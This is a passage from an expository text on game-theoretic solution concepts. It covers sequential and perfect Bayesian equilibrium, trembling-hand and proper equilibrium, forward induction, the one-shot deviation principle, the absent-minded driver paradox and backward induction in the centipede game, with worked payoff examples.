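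*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) illustrates the conflict with a three-player game. A coin toss decides whether player 1 or player 3 moves first, and the other moves last. Player 2 always moves second, and nobody learns how the coin landed. Players 1 and 3 both plan to end the game if they move first, so player 2 moves only if one of them has deviated. Player 2 can take a certain payoff of 2 or bet on the order, getting 3 if right and 0 if wrong. Taking the 2 is optimal only if player 2 assigns each order a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Equal trembles by players 1 and 3 justify such a belief. But any single conjecture that produces it must have both players deviating with positive probability. Player 2 should then expect the last player to deviate as well, whereas under sequential rationality player 2 assumes that everyone will now follow the plan.

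Bonanno objects on more practical grounds that it is typically hard to show that an equilibrium satisfies the definition, and that the limit condition has no clear interpretation. Hillas and Kohlberg are more favourable, citing 1994 work by Kohlberg and Philip Reny that derives consistency from the idea that what players see in one play of the game would not change their assessment of another, identical play. This derivation makes the condition less arbitrary, but it doesn't determine what the incumbent in the one-step game should believe.

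### Competing definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Many authors want a stronger concept than weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium without the limits of sequential equilibrium. They use "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" for concepts between the two, but their requirements differ. Milchtaich calls the notion "somewhat nebulous" and notes that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole defined it precisely in 1991, but only for a special class of games.

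One such requirement applies at any information set that a player could reach by changing only their own strategy. The player must form beliefs there by applying Bayes' rule to the other players' unchanged strategies, because the player's own deviation is no reason to revise their view of anyone else. Another requirement, preconsistency, is that a player's later beliefs follow from their earlier ones by Bayes' rule where possible. Neither requirement removes the threat from the two-step game, because the incumbent moves only once and cannot bring about entry itself. A simple fix is to require the weak conditions in every subgame. In the subgame after In, the entrant's plan leads to In1 for certain, so Bayes' rule gives $\mu = 0$.

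Bonanno's own definition borrows from the theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It requires a single plausibility ranking of all histories. Adding an action that the strategy uses leaves a history as plausible as before, and adding any other action makes it less plausible. At each information set, the player gives positive probability only to the most plausible histories there. In the two-step game, In followed by In1 is as plausible as In alone, while In followed by In2 is less plausible, so the incumbent must believe it faces In1. In the one-step game, both ways of entering are less plausible than Out, but the ranking can put either one above the other, so the definition doesn't rule out the threat, and neither does sequential equilibrium.

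Beliefs off the path are often arbitrary, so Milchtaich instead defines an equilibrium that does not depend on picking one. An agnostic sequential equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a sequential equilibrium with every consistent belief system. This rules out (Out, Fight) in the one-step game, because $\mu = 0$ is also consistent and fighting is not a best response under that belief. (In1, Accommodate) satisfies the definition, because play reaches the incumbent and Bayes' rule leaves only one belief.

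However, such an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose staying out gave the entrant a payoff of 3. The entrant would then stay out whatever the incumbent planned, but no plan for the incumbent would be optimal under every belief. Milchtaich therefore also allows a set of profiles as a solution. Here the set contains every profile in which the entrant stays out, whatever the incumbent plans.

Agnosticism also ignores the entrant's payoffs. If we swap the entrant's payoffs from In1 and In2, In1 becomes the dominated way to enter. A price war is then the sensible reply to a surprise entry, but the agnostic concept still rules it out because the belief that the entrant chose In1 remains consistent. Milchtaich suggests discarding beliefs that don't fit the deviator's interests, which makes agnostic equilibria easier to find.

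*Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) proposes a relaxed version of sequential equilibrium in which players need not respond optimally at information sets that their own strategies rule out. Trembles in this version represent unusual types of player instead of mistakes at single moves.

### Selten's horse and the trembling hand

Selten had reached a related concept before Kreps and Wilson. His 1975 paper contains a three-player game, later known as Selten's horse, that again has no proper subgames, so subgame perfection rules out none of its Nash equilibria. Player 1 goes left or right. If player 1 goes right, player 2 goes left or right. If either goes left, player 3 moves without knowing which of them did.

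| Play | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 left, 3 left | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 left, 3 right | 3, 2, 2 |
| 1 right, 2 left, 3 left | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 right, 2 left, 3 right | 4, 4, 0 |
| 1 right, 2 right | 1, 1, 1 |

Player 2's node is alone in its information set, but the part of the tree that starts there contains only one of the two nodes in player 3's information set. A subgame cannot split an information set, so this part of the tree is not a subgame.

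Let $p_i$ be the probability that player $i$ goes right. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), in *Taming Selten's Horse with Impulse Response*, list two families of equilibria:

$$p_1 = 0,\ p_2 \ge \tfrac13,\ p_3 = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_1 = p_2 = 1,\ p_3 \le \tfrac14.$$

In the family with $p_1 = 0$, player 1 goes left, player 3 goes right, and the payoffs are (3, 2, 2). Going right instead would give player 1 an expected payoff of $4(1-p_2) + p_2 = 4 - 3p_2$, which is at most 3 exactly when $p_2 \ge 1/3$. So player 1 goes left only because player 2 plans to go right often enough. But if player 2 had to move and expected player 3 to go right, going left would give player 2 a payoff of 4, while going right would give only 1. Like the incumbent's plan to fight, player 2's plan is one that player 2 would not want to carry out. Sequential rationality rules it out without requiring us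 to specify beliefs, because player 2 knows exactly which point the game has reached.

In the other family, players 1 and 2 both go right, so player 3 never moves and everybody gets 1. Let $\mu$ be the probability player 3 assigns to player 1, rather than player 2, having gone left. Going right then gives player 3 an expected payoff of $2\mu$ and going left gives $1 - \mu$, so going left is optimal when $\mu \le 1/3$. Such beliefs can be consistent, for instance if player 2 is three times as likely as player 1 to go left by mistake. The credible outcome is worse for all three players than (3, 2, 2), so a test for credibility need not select outcomes that the players prefer.

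Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium starts from the idea that players sometimes make mistakes. A profile $\sigma$ is trembling-hand perfect if there is a sequence of completely mixed profiles $\sigma^k$ converging to $\sigma$ such that what $\sigma$ prescribes at every information set is optimal against each $\sigma^k$. In the horse, any small chance that player 1 goes right by mistake gives player 2 a reason to choose well. Selten proves in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that every finite extensive game with perfect recall has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Every such equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium, so these games have sequential equilibria too.

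Sequential equilibrium uses trembles only to produce beliefs, while trembling-hand perfection also requires each player's strategy to be optimal against the trembles themselves. In the earlier example, the incumbent sends sealed orders before it learns whether the entrant has come in. If the entrant is certain to stay out, the incumbent believes this, and ordering a fight and ordering accommodation both give it 2. So (Out, Fight) is a sequential equilibrium. It is not trembling-hand perfect, because even the smallest chance of entry makes ordering accommodation strictly better. Such differences depend on exact ties in payoffs. Hillas and Kohlberg report a theorem that, for almost all payoffs on a given tree, the sequential and trembling-hand perfect strategy profiles are the same.

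Trembling-hand perfection does not rule out the threat to fight in the one-step game, even though the threat relies on the incumbent believing that the entrant chose the dominated way in. Suppose the entrant plays In2 by mistake with probability $1/k$ and In1 with probability $1/k^2$. Fighting is then the incumbent's best response for every $k > 1$, and staying out remains best for the entrant as long as the incumbent rarely fails to fight.

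Neugebauer and Abdolkarim Sadrieh, with Selten until his death, also had people play the horse in a laboratory in Magdeburg between 2010 and 2021. In each period a participant chose how often to go right in 100 automated plays. The outcome (3, 2, 2) was much more common than (1, 1, 1). When the same three people stayed together, the two outcomes made up about 73% and 10% of plays. In the sessions of 50 periods with changing partners, the figures were 37% and 17%. Longer sessions did not bring play closer to the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, as Neugebauer and colleagues had expected.

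This counts against trembling-hand perfection as a forecast, but it doesn't show that people plan as player 2 does in the imperfect equilibrium. Player 2's most common choice was never to go right, which is the best reply to a player 3 who goes right. In an earlier draft covering the 50-period sessions, Neugebauer and colleagues report that in about 61% of choices, player 2 went right less often than any equilibrium with payoffs (3, 2, 2) allows. Player 1 could often have gained by going right and collecting 4, but many in that role did not try. Participants seem to have settled on play that paid everyone fairly well but is not an equilibrium of the single game.

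### Costly mistakes and the intentions behind a move

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, restricts the trembles by requiring players to make worse mistakes far less often. A completely mixed profile is $\varepsilon$-proper if, whenever one of a player's strategies is strictly worse than another against the other players' strategies, the player uses the worse one at most $\varepsilon$ times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of $\varepsilon$-proper profiles as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

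This removes the threat that rests on the incumbent's belief in In2. In2 is strictly worse for the entrant than In1 whatever the incumbent does, so its probability is at most $\varepsilon$ times that of In1. The incumbent's belief in In2 is then at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, far below the 1/2 needed to justify fighting, so it accommodates. The premise is open to doubt, because if a tremble is literally a slip of the hand, there is no obvious reason why worse mistakes should be less likely.

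Forward induction leads to the same conclusion without assuming that players make mistakes. The incumbent instead infers the entrant's intentions from its earlier move. An entrant that has come in must have meant to gain by it, and In2 is never a better way to do that than In1. The incumbent should therefore conclude that the entrant chose In1. Deleting In2 gives the original entry game, where subgame perfection rules out the empty threat.

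Proper equilibrium and forward induction do not always agree. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a game, originally from Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, in which player 1 can take an outside option or go in. After going in, player 1 chooses U or D while player 2 simultaneously chooses L or R:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside option** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **In, then U** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **In, then D** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

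Player 2 would like player 1 to stay out, and can bring this about by planning R. The plan is subgame perfect because (D, R) is a Nash equilibrium of the subgame. It is also proper. If player 1 expects R, going in yields 0 with U and 1 with D, so U is the worse mistake and player 1 makes it less often. Player 2 therefore expects D if player 1 goes in, and R is the best reply to D.

Forward induction rules this out. Going in and choosing D never yields player 1 more than 1, while the outside option yields 2 for certain, so a player 1 who goes in must be aiming for the 4 that comes from U. Player 2's threat fails because it relies on treating this deliberate move as a mistake. Player 2 should instead choose L, and player 1, expecting this, goes in.

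How far to push this reasoning is an open matter, and there is no agreed formal definition. Eric van Damme proposed that if exactly one equilibrium of the game after entry beats the outside option, a player who goes in should count as announcing it. Hillas and Kohlberg object that this can ask too much. In van Damme's example player 1 can take an outside option worth 2 or play the following game:

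| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Only the equilibrium (U, L) gives player 1 more than 2. But player 1 could also get 3 from D if player 2 chose C, so player 2, on seeing player 1 enter, may reasonably be unsure whether player 1 intends U or D. If player 2 might choose either L or C, staying out can be player 1's best choice. In the game of Kohlberg and Mertens, however, no expectation about player 2's choice could make it worthwhile to enter and play D, so the inference from entry is much safer there.

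### How the concepts are related

A proper equilibrium of the strategic form gives a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that strategic form. Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential, every sequential equilibrium is both subgame perfect and weakly perfect Bayesian, and all of them are Nash equilibria. None of these implications holds in reverse. The entry examples distinguish most of the concepts. The table shows which concepts rule out the profile in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight.

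| | Fighting always worse | In2 dominated, one step | In2 dominated, two steps | Sealed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subgame perfect** | survives | survives | removed | survives |
| **Weak perfect Bayesian** | removed | survives | survives | survives |
| **Sequential** | removed | survives | removed | survives |
| **Trembling-hand perfect** | removed | survives | removed | removed |
| **Proper** | removed | removed | removed | removed |

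Trembling-hand perfection excludes weakly dominated strategies with sealed orders, but it may not in larger trees. In an example by Mertens, two players who agree on what to do vote on which of them should do it. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks one of them. Each player does at least as well by voting for themselves and then deciding correctly, since this reduces the chance of a blunder by the other. But in a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, players also allow for their own future blunders. At least one player is at least as likely as the other to blunder, and that player does better to vote for the other. So every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of this game uses a weakly dominated strategy.

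Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids the problem by having players take account of other players' future mistakes but not their own. Quasi-perfect equilibria are sequential and never use weakly dominated strategies. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) builds a further refinement on the contrast between the two concepts. The two coincide when each player moves only once, as in the one-step entry game, so quasi-perfection does not remove that threat either.

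### Judging strategies from the table or from the tree

The entrant with a dominated way of entering chooses among the same three options whether it decides in one step or two. In the two-step tree, it has two strategies that begin with Out, but they always lead to the same payoffs. Once these strategies are merged, the two trees have the same strategic form, yet their sets of sequential equilibrium outcomes differ.

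Kohlberg and Mertens argued in 1986 that this is a fault in the solution concept. They held that which behaviour fits the players' incentives should depend only on the reduced strategic form, which is the payoff table without strategies that duplicate another strategy or a mixture of others. As Hillas and Kohlberg restate the argument, a player who had to decide everything in advance could consider every issue that might come up during play, and each issue would affect the player's incentives just as it would later. Govindan and Wilson (2006) call this requirement invariance and say it is meant to exclude "some kinds of presentation effects".

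Selten took the opposite view, that reducing the tree to a table loses information. The following game from Hillas and Kohlberg's survey supports him at first sight. Player 1 can take 5 and leave player 2 with 4, or go in and play this simultaneous game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

Every Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game gives player 1 at least 6, so in the tree player 1 should go in rather than take the 5. In the table for the whole game, no strategy dominates any other, and in one equilibrium player 1 takes the 5 because player 2 would choose L or C with equal probability, so going in would yield only 4 from U and 3.5 from D. On Selten's view, this equilibrium fails in the tree but may be stable if the players choose their whole strategies at once.

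The other side replies that dominance was too crude a test. A proper equilibrium of the table is sequential, and therefore subgame perfect, in every tree with that table. The equilibrium in which player 1 takes the 5 is not subgame perfect in this tree, so it cannot be proper. The table therefore contains enough information to reject it, and one can carry out backward induction from the table. But this doesn't show that players who choose once and simultaneously have a reason to think that way, so that part of Selten's objection remains.

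Invariance also has a price. In another of Kohlberg and Mertens's examples, player 1 can take 1 from player 2 for certain or play matching pennies against player 2 for stakes of 2. Matching pennies is worth 0 on average, so player 1 takes the 1. Now add an action after player 1 declines the sure gain. It leads by chance to the sure gain with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to a bet on one side of matching pennies. This is only a lottery over options that player 1 had already, so the reduced table stays the same for every $\alpha$. But the unique sequential equilibrium has player 2 choose L with probability

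$$\frac{4 - 3\alpha}{8 - 4\alpha},$$

which falls from 1/2 towards 1/4 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. No rule that selects a single equilibrium can depend on the reduced table alone and also agree with backward induction in all of these trees.

Kohlberg and Mertens concluded that a solution should be a set of equilibria, which they called strategically stable. Player 1 takes the sure gain in all of these trees, and in the original game that choice is best whenever player 2 plays L with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. A set of equilibria can fix player 1's choice and leave player 2's response open within that range. Selten's approach gives a definite plan at every information set, but the plan can change with the way the modeller draws the tree.

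## Changing one action or the whole remaining plan

Sequential rationality compares a player's plan with every other plan for the rest of the game. It is much easier to check one action at a time, taking the player's own later choices as given. *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (Battigalli, 2026) defines both kinds of optimality at every point where the player might have to move. A strategy is one-step optimal if changing only the action at that point never does better, and sequentially optimal if changing the whole remaining plan never does better.

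Let $V(s \mid H)$ be the player's expected payoff from strategy $s$, starting at information set $H$, given the player's belief there and the other players' strategies. Let $s^{H,a}$ be the strategy that chooses action $a$ at $H$ and otherwise agrees with $s$. The two requirements are

$$V(s \mid H) \ge V(s^{H,a} \mid H) \ \text{ for all } H, a \qquad \text{and} \qquad V(s \mid H) \ge V(t \mid H) \ \text{ for all } H, t,$$

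where $t$ stands for any strategy of the same player.

In one of Battigalli's examples, player 1 can take a sure payoff of 2 or go in. If she goes in, both players simultaneously choose B or S, and she gets 3 if both choose B, 1 if both choose S and 0 otherwise. Suppose she is certain that player 2 would choose B, but her plan is to take the 2, and to choose S if she does go in. At the start, no single change to this plan helps her, because going in and choosing S gives 0, and replacing the unused S with B still gives 2. Changing both gives 3. The one-step test still finds the error because it also checks her choice after she goes in, where B gives 3 and S gives 0.

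By the one-shot deviation principle, a one-step optimal strategy is also sequentially optimal in finite games with perfect recall, provided the player's beliefs fit together. To prove it, suppose $s$ is one-step optimal but some other plan $t$ does better from $H$ on. With perfect recall, a player's own information sets form a tree, so we can find a last one at which $t$ departs from $s$. From there on, the two plans differ only in that one action, and the action in $s$ is at least as good. Switching $t$ to that action therefore cannot make it worse. We then do the same with the last remaining departure, and repeat until $t$ has become $s$. Since no switch made the plan worse, $s$ does at least as well as the original $t$, which contradicts the assumption that $t$ does better.

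In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces the idea to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, which concerned a single decision-maker. It carries over to games because each player faces a single-person problem once we hold the other players' strategies fixed. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has over a million strategies, but we need to check only 20 single changes.

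### Beliefs that fit together

With imperfect information, the proof can fail because it compares payoffs at one information set using beliefs from another. Suppose player 2 secretly puts a coin in box A or box B. Player 1 can stop with a payoff of 1 or continue. If she continues, she picks a box and gets 3 if it holds the coin and 0 if not. She learns nothing between her two choices. At the start she is certain that the coin is in A, but if she continued she would become certain that it is in B.

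She plans to take the 1, and to pick B if she ever goes on. Picking B is optimal given what she would believe by then. Going on and picking B is worth 0 under her present belief, so she has no reason to change only her first action. But going on and picking A is worth 3 under the same belief, so she would gain by changing both actions. The plan is therefore one-step optimal but not sequentially optimal.

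Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path allows these beliefs, because her plan never takes her to the boxes. Preconsistency excludes them, because her own decision to go on is no evidence about the coin, so her later belief has to match her earlier one. In *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth showed that a weak condition of this kind is enough for the principle to hold. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* shows that a still weaker condition, called updating consistency, is both necessary and sufficient. If it fails, then for some payoffs a plan can pass every one-action test without being the best plan.

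### Infinitely many stages

The proof also requires the number of departures to be finite. Suppose a single player decides at stages 1, 2, 3 and so on whether to stop or continue. Stopping at any stage gives 0 and continuing forever gives 1. Under the strategy "always stop", a player who continues once will stop at the next stage and still get 0. Changing the action at one stage, or at any finite number of stages, therefore doesn't help, but continuing at every stage raises the payoff from 0 to 1.

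This problem lacks continuity at infinity. Ray's version of the condition requires that for any path through the tree and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a number $N$ such that every path sharing its first $N$ nodes has a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of that path's payoff. Here a player can continue for a billion stages and still have the whole payoff of 1 at stake. Now suppose the condition holds and some plan improves on $s$ by $2\varepsilon$. We can follow that plan for $N$ steps, then return to $s$, and keep a gain of at least $\varepsilon$. This new plan makes only finitely many departures from $s$, so the earlier argument applies.

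Discounting produces continuity at infinity when payoffs per round are bounded. Two histories of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that agree for $N$ rounds can differ in value by at most $3\delta^N/(1-\delta)$, which is less than 0.001 for $\delta = 0.9$ and $N = 100$. Confirming that grim trigger is subgame perfect therefore requires checking only a single defection after a history with no defections and a single act of cooperation after a defection.

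Battigalli proves the principle for a broad class of infinite games with continuous payoffs, again by approximating them with finite games. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove it for large games with perfect information when payoffs are continuous at infinity or when each player moves only finitely often.

The proof also assumes that unnoticeable differences between successive outcomes never add up to a noticeable one. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, consider players who cannot tell very close values apart. Over a "huge" number of steps, each step can make no noticeable difference even though the first and last outcomes differ plainly. For backward induction to work, Sakahara and Sato have to assume that no such chains occur.

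### One player as many agents

The one-action test holds a player's later choices fixed, much as Nash equilibrium holds the other players' choices fixed. Selten formalized this analogy in his 1975 paper with the agent form of a game, in which a separate agent chooses at each information set and all the agents of one player have that player's payoffs. Trembling-hand perfection treats these agents' mistakes as independent, so players must guard against their own future mistakes.

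Splitting a player into separate agents can weaken the Nash test. In Battigalli's example, suppose player 2 plans B, and player 1 plans to take the 2 but would choose S after going in. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 could get 3 by changing both choices. It is a Nash equilibrium in the agent form, because the first agent would get 0 by going in and the second never moves, so neither gains by changing its own choice. Ruling it out there requires best responses at unreached information sets as well. The infinite stopping problem shows that even this requirement may not be enough. If a different agent decides at each stage, "always stop" is subgame perfect, since no agent can bring about endless continuation alone.

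Battigalli regards one-step optimality as the more basic idea of rational planning, and calls it a kind of "intra-personal equilibrium". A player who can predict what she will do later should choose now given that prediction. On this view, sequential optimality is a further property that such plans have if the player's preferences are consistent over time.

The economist Robert Strotz had used the same device in 1956 for people with inconsistent preferences. He treated a person as a series of selves, each in control only of its own moment. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) reports that, in a finite problem, if the person has constant tastes and perfect recall, the sequential equilibria among the selves lead to the same outcomes as the undivided person's optimal strategies.

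### Empty threats and shifting tastes

In discussing multiple selves, Rapsch (2024), *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, describes an empty threat as a plan that is optimal today but suboptimal in the future it is meant to prevent. The incumbent's plan to fight in the entry game is an example. The incumbent moves only once, so the one-action and whole-plan tests coincide, and both reject the threat.

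The incumbent's tastes are the same before and after entry, and one plan, to accommodate, is a best response at both times.

When tastes shift, there may be no plan that is optimal both before and after the shift. Suppose a person always counts anything due on a later day at half its value. On Monday they can take 2.5 at once or leave the money invested. If they leave it, they can take 4 on Tuesday or wait for 6 on Wednesday.

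| Plan | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Take 2.5 on Monday | 2.5 | – |
| Leave it, take 4 on Tuesday | 2 | 4 |
| Leave it, wait for 6 on Wednesday | 3 | 3 |

On Monday the best plan is to wait for the 6, but on Tuesday the person would rather take the 4. Every complete plan is therefore suboptimal on one of the two days, so none is sequentially optimal. Rapsch notes that with inconsistent tastes, requiring best responses everywhere rules out plans that are optimal today but not tomorrow, and may also rule out plans that are optimal tomorrow but not today.

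The one-action test still gives an answer. The Monday self takes the 2.5, because the Tuesday self would take the 4, which is worth only 2 on Monday. This is the equilibrium among Strotz's selves, but on Monday the person would give up as much as 0.5 to remove the option of taking the 4 on Tuesday. Removing it would be a commitment like those Schelling described, except that it is aimed at the same person a day later.

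Rapsch therefore calls a player's tastes consistent if the player uses the same utility function at all of their information sets. A player who fails this condition can be split into agents with one information set each, who satisfy it automatically. The agents' equilibrium may not be good for the person, since Monday's and Tuesday's preferences now have equal standing.

### The absent-minded driver

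Without perfect recall, the two tests can give different results even if tastes never change. Suppose you choose L or R, forget which, and then choose l or r. You get 2 for R and r, 1 for L and l, and 0 for a mismatch. If you plan L and l, changing either choice alone lowers your payoff to 0, but changing both raises it to 2. Piccione and Rubinstein use a problem of this form to show that the selves can be stuck with an inferior plan.

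In their best-known example, even the optimal plan seems to fail. A driver leaving a bar has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one. Both exits are therefore in a single information set, and he must plan the same action for both.

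If he cannot randomise, his best plan is to continue, which gives 1, since planning to exit always means taking the first exit and getting 0. When he reaches an intersection, having planned to continue, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth $\frac12 \cdot 0 + \frac12 \cdot 4 = 2$, so he wants to change his plan, although he always knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences have not changed. But if he would exit at any intersection, this must be the first, so he should continue. If he plans to continue, the two intersections are equally likely again, and he again prefers to exit.

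Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, his expected payoff in the bar is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is greatest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. With this plan, he reaches the second intersection on two trips out of three. Over many trips, 60% of his arrivals at an intersection are therefore at the first one. Let $\alpha$ be this proportion. If he can now choose a new $p$ for the rest of the drive, his expected payoff is

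$$\alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p).$$

For $\alpha = 0.6$ the best choice is $p = 1/3$, worth 1.8, while keeping to $p = 2/3$, the optimal plan from the bar, is worth 1.6, so he would want to revise that plan. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is $p = 4/9$, which is worth less than the optimal plan from the bar, at $32/27$, or about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They reject the assumption that a driver at one intersection can also choose what he does at the other. In their view, he controls only his present action and should take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. Suppose he continues there with probability $p = 2/3$. Exiting now is worth $0.4 \cdot 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth $\frac13 \cdot 4 + \frac23 \cdot 1 = 2$ at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so on average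 $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.4 \cdot 1 = 1.6$. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Aumann and colleagues add, in *The Forgetful Passenger*, that the decision that is optimal in planning is always optimal in action too.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a version of this result, but they don't think it settles the matter. In their reply to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should treat a change of action as a one-off when he is about to face identical circumstances in the same state of mind. The result also depends on how he forms his belief. If he instead divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the intersections on it, then $\alpha = 2/3$ here. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would no longer be willing to randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein do find a fault in this rule, because in another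 problem it leads a forgetful person to accept repeated bets that lose money on average.

Itzhak Gilboa's answer is to change the model. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that an information set should never contain two decision nodes on the same path. He divides the driver into two agents with the same payoffs, and chance decides which of them meets the first intersection. Each agent acts at most once on any trip and still doesn't know which intersection it is at. If the agents continue with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected payoff is

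$$\tfrac12\,p(4 - 3q) + \tfrac12\,q(4 - 3p) = 2p + 2q - 3pq.$$

The agent choosing $p$ gains $2 - 3q$ per unit increase in $p$, so it is willing to randomise only if $q = 2/3$. Likewise, the agent choosing $q$ is willing to randomise only if $p = 2/3$. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both continue with probability 2/3, as the driver planned in the bar.

Rapsch reaches the same value in a more general theory, where a random draw selects a game tree. In that theory, no path can cross an information set twice. This rule, which Rapsch calls the "Heraclitus property", excludes Piccione and Rubinstein's original diagram, but the story can still be modelled with two agents. Rapsch proves that if each agent is equally likely to come first and both continue with the same probability $p$, they are in equilibrium exactly when $p = 2/3$.

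Piccione and Rubinstein object that such a game "fits neither any physical description nor any reasonable perception of the situation". They also point out that it has an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. This equilibrium takes the driver home half the time and is worth 2. The real driver cannot achieve that much with any plan, because he cannot tell his two selves apart. Rapsch excludes the equilibrium by requiring both agents to exit with the same probability, on the grounds that the problem is symmetric and the two agents are really one person. That is a reasonable way to represent this driver, but it is an added assumption that does not follow from best responses at every information set.

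## Whether players can be assumed rational after an unexpected move

Sequential rationality requires a player to have a good plan even at information sets that play never reaches in equilibrium. To make one, the player has to predict what the others would do from there on, and the standard assumption is that they would choose rationally. But play reaches such an information set only if someone has departed from the equilibrium, so it is unclear why anyone should still expect the player who deviated to be rational.

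### The centipede game

Game theorists usually discuss this objection using the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In a short version with payoffs from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Ann and Bob take turns, starting with Ann, and each can end the game by going out or continue it by staying in. Ann moves at most twice and Bob at most once.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
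|---|---|---|
| Ann goes out at her first move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob goes out | 1 | 4 |
| Ann goes out at her second move | 4 | 3 |
| Ann stays in at her second move | 3 | 6 |

By backward induction, Ann goes out immediately, although both players would do better if each stayed in once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* separates the assumptions behind this result:

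1. Ann is rational, so at her second move she would take 4 rather than 3.
2. Bob is rational and knows that Ann is. He expects only 3 from staying in, so he would go out and take 4.
3. Ann knows that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. She expects only 1 from staying in, so she goes out and takes 2.

These assumptions are much weaker than common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues that backward induction doesn't need common knowledge of rationality, and that the theory of the game becomes inconsistent at some information set if it assumes it.

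The inconsistency appears if Bob also knows everything that Ann knows under the third assumption. He can then follow her reasoning and conclude that she will go out immediately. If she stays in, something he thought he knew is false. He had planned to go out because he expected Ann to choose rationally at her second move, and this may be the belief he should give up.

Suppose Bob now thinks Ann will stay in again with probability $r$. Staying in is then worth $3(1-r) + 6r = 3 + 3r$ to him, which is more than 4 if $r$ is above 1/3. Ann can anticipate this. If she thinks Bob would stay in with probability $b$, staying in is worth at least $(1-b) + 4b = 1 + 3b$ to her, which is more than 2 if $b$ is above 1/3. A perfectly rational Ann might therefore stay in because she expects Bob to doubt her rationality. But if Bob sees that she could have had this reason, he can no longer conclude from her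 move that she is irrational.

### What Bob may conclude about Ann

Ken Binmore questioned the rationality of backward induction in 1987. He accepted that a deviation can change what players expect of each other, and concluded that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies afterward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Reny argued that rationality can remain common knowledge throughout a game only in trivial cases where the equilibrium path reaches every node. In the centipede game, Bob would have to stop assuming that rationality is common knowledge once Ann stayed in.

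Selten's trembling-hand model avoids the problem by treating a deviation as a slip. If Ann's mistakes at different moves are independent, Bob learns nothing about her next choice from her first mistake. This is consistent, but it requires Bob to explain every surprise as a separate accident, however many there are.

Robert Aumann defended backward induction with a theorem in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). His model has a set of possible states, each of which fixes a complete strategy for every player. Players know their own strategies but may be unable to tell some states apart, and they know an event if it holds in every state they consider possible. A player is substantively rational if, at each of their nodes, reached or not, they know of no other strategy that would give them more from there on. Let $R$ be the event that all players are rational in this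 sense, and $K(E)$ the event that everyone knows $E$. Common knowledge of rationality is then

$$CK(R) = R \cap K(R) \cap K(K(R)) \cap \dots$$

Aumann proved that in every state in $CK(R)$, play follows the backward-induction path, provided no player is indifferent between different endings. In the short centipede game, Ann's strategy must be to take the 4 at her second move. Bob knows this, so his strategy must be to go out, and Ann knows that.

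In Aumann's model, "knowledge" means what players know at the start of play. In a state where rationality is common knowledge, Ann goes out, so Bob never has to revise his knowledge after a surprise. His strategy at the unreached node must be rational given that initial knowledge.

In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern recalls a round table at a 1998 conference where Aumann said that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker then said that it doesn't. Both had correct proofs and seemed to be using the same definitions.

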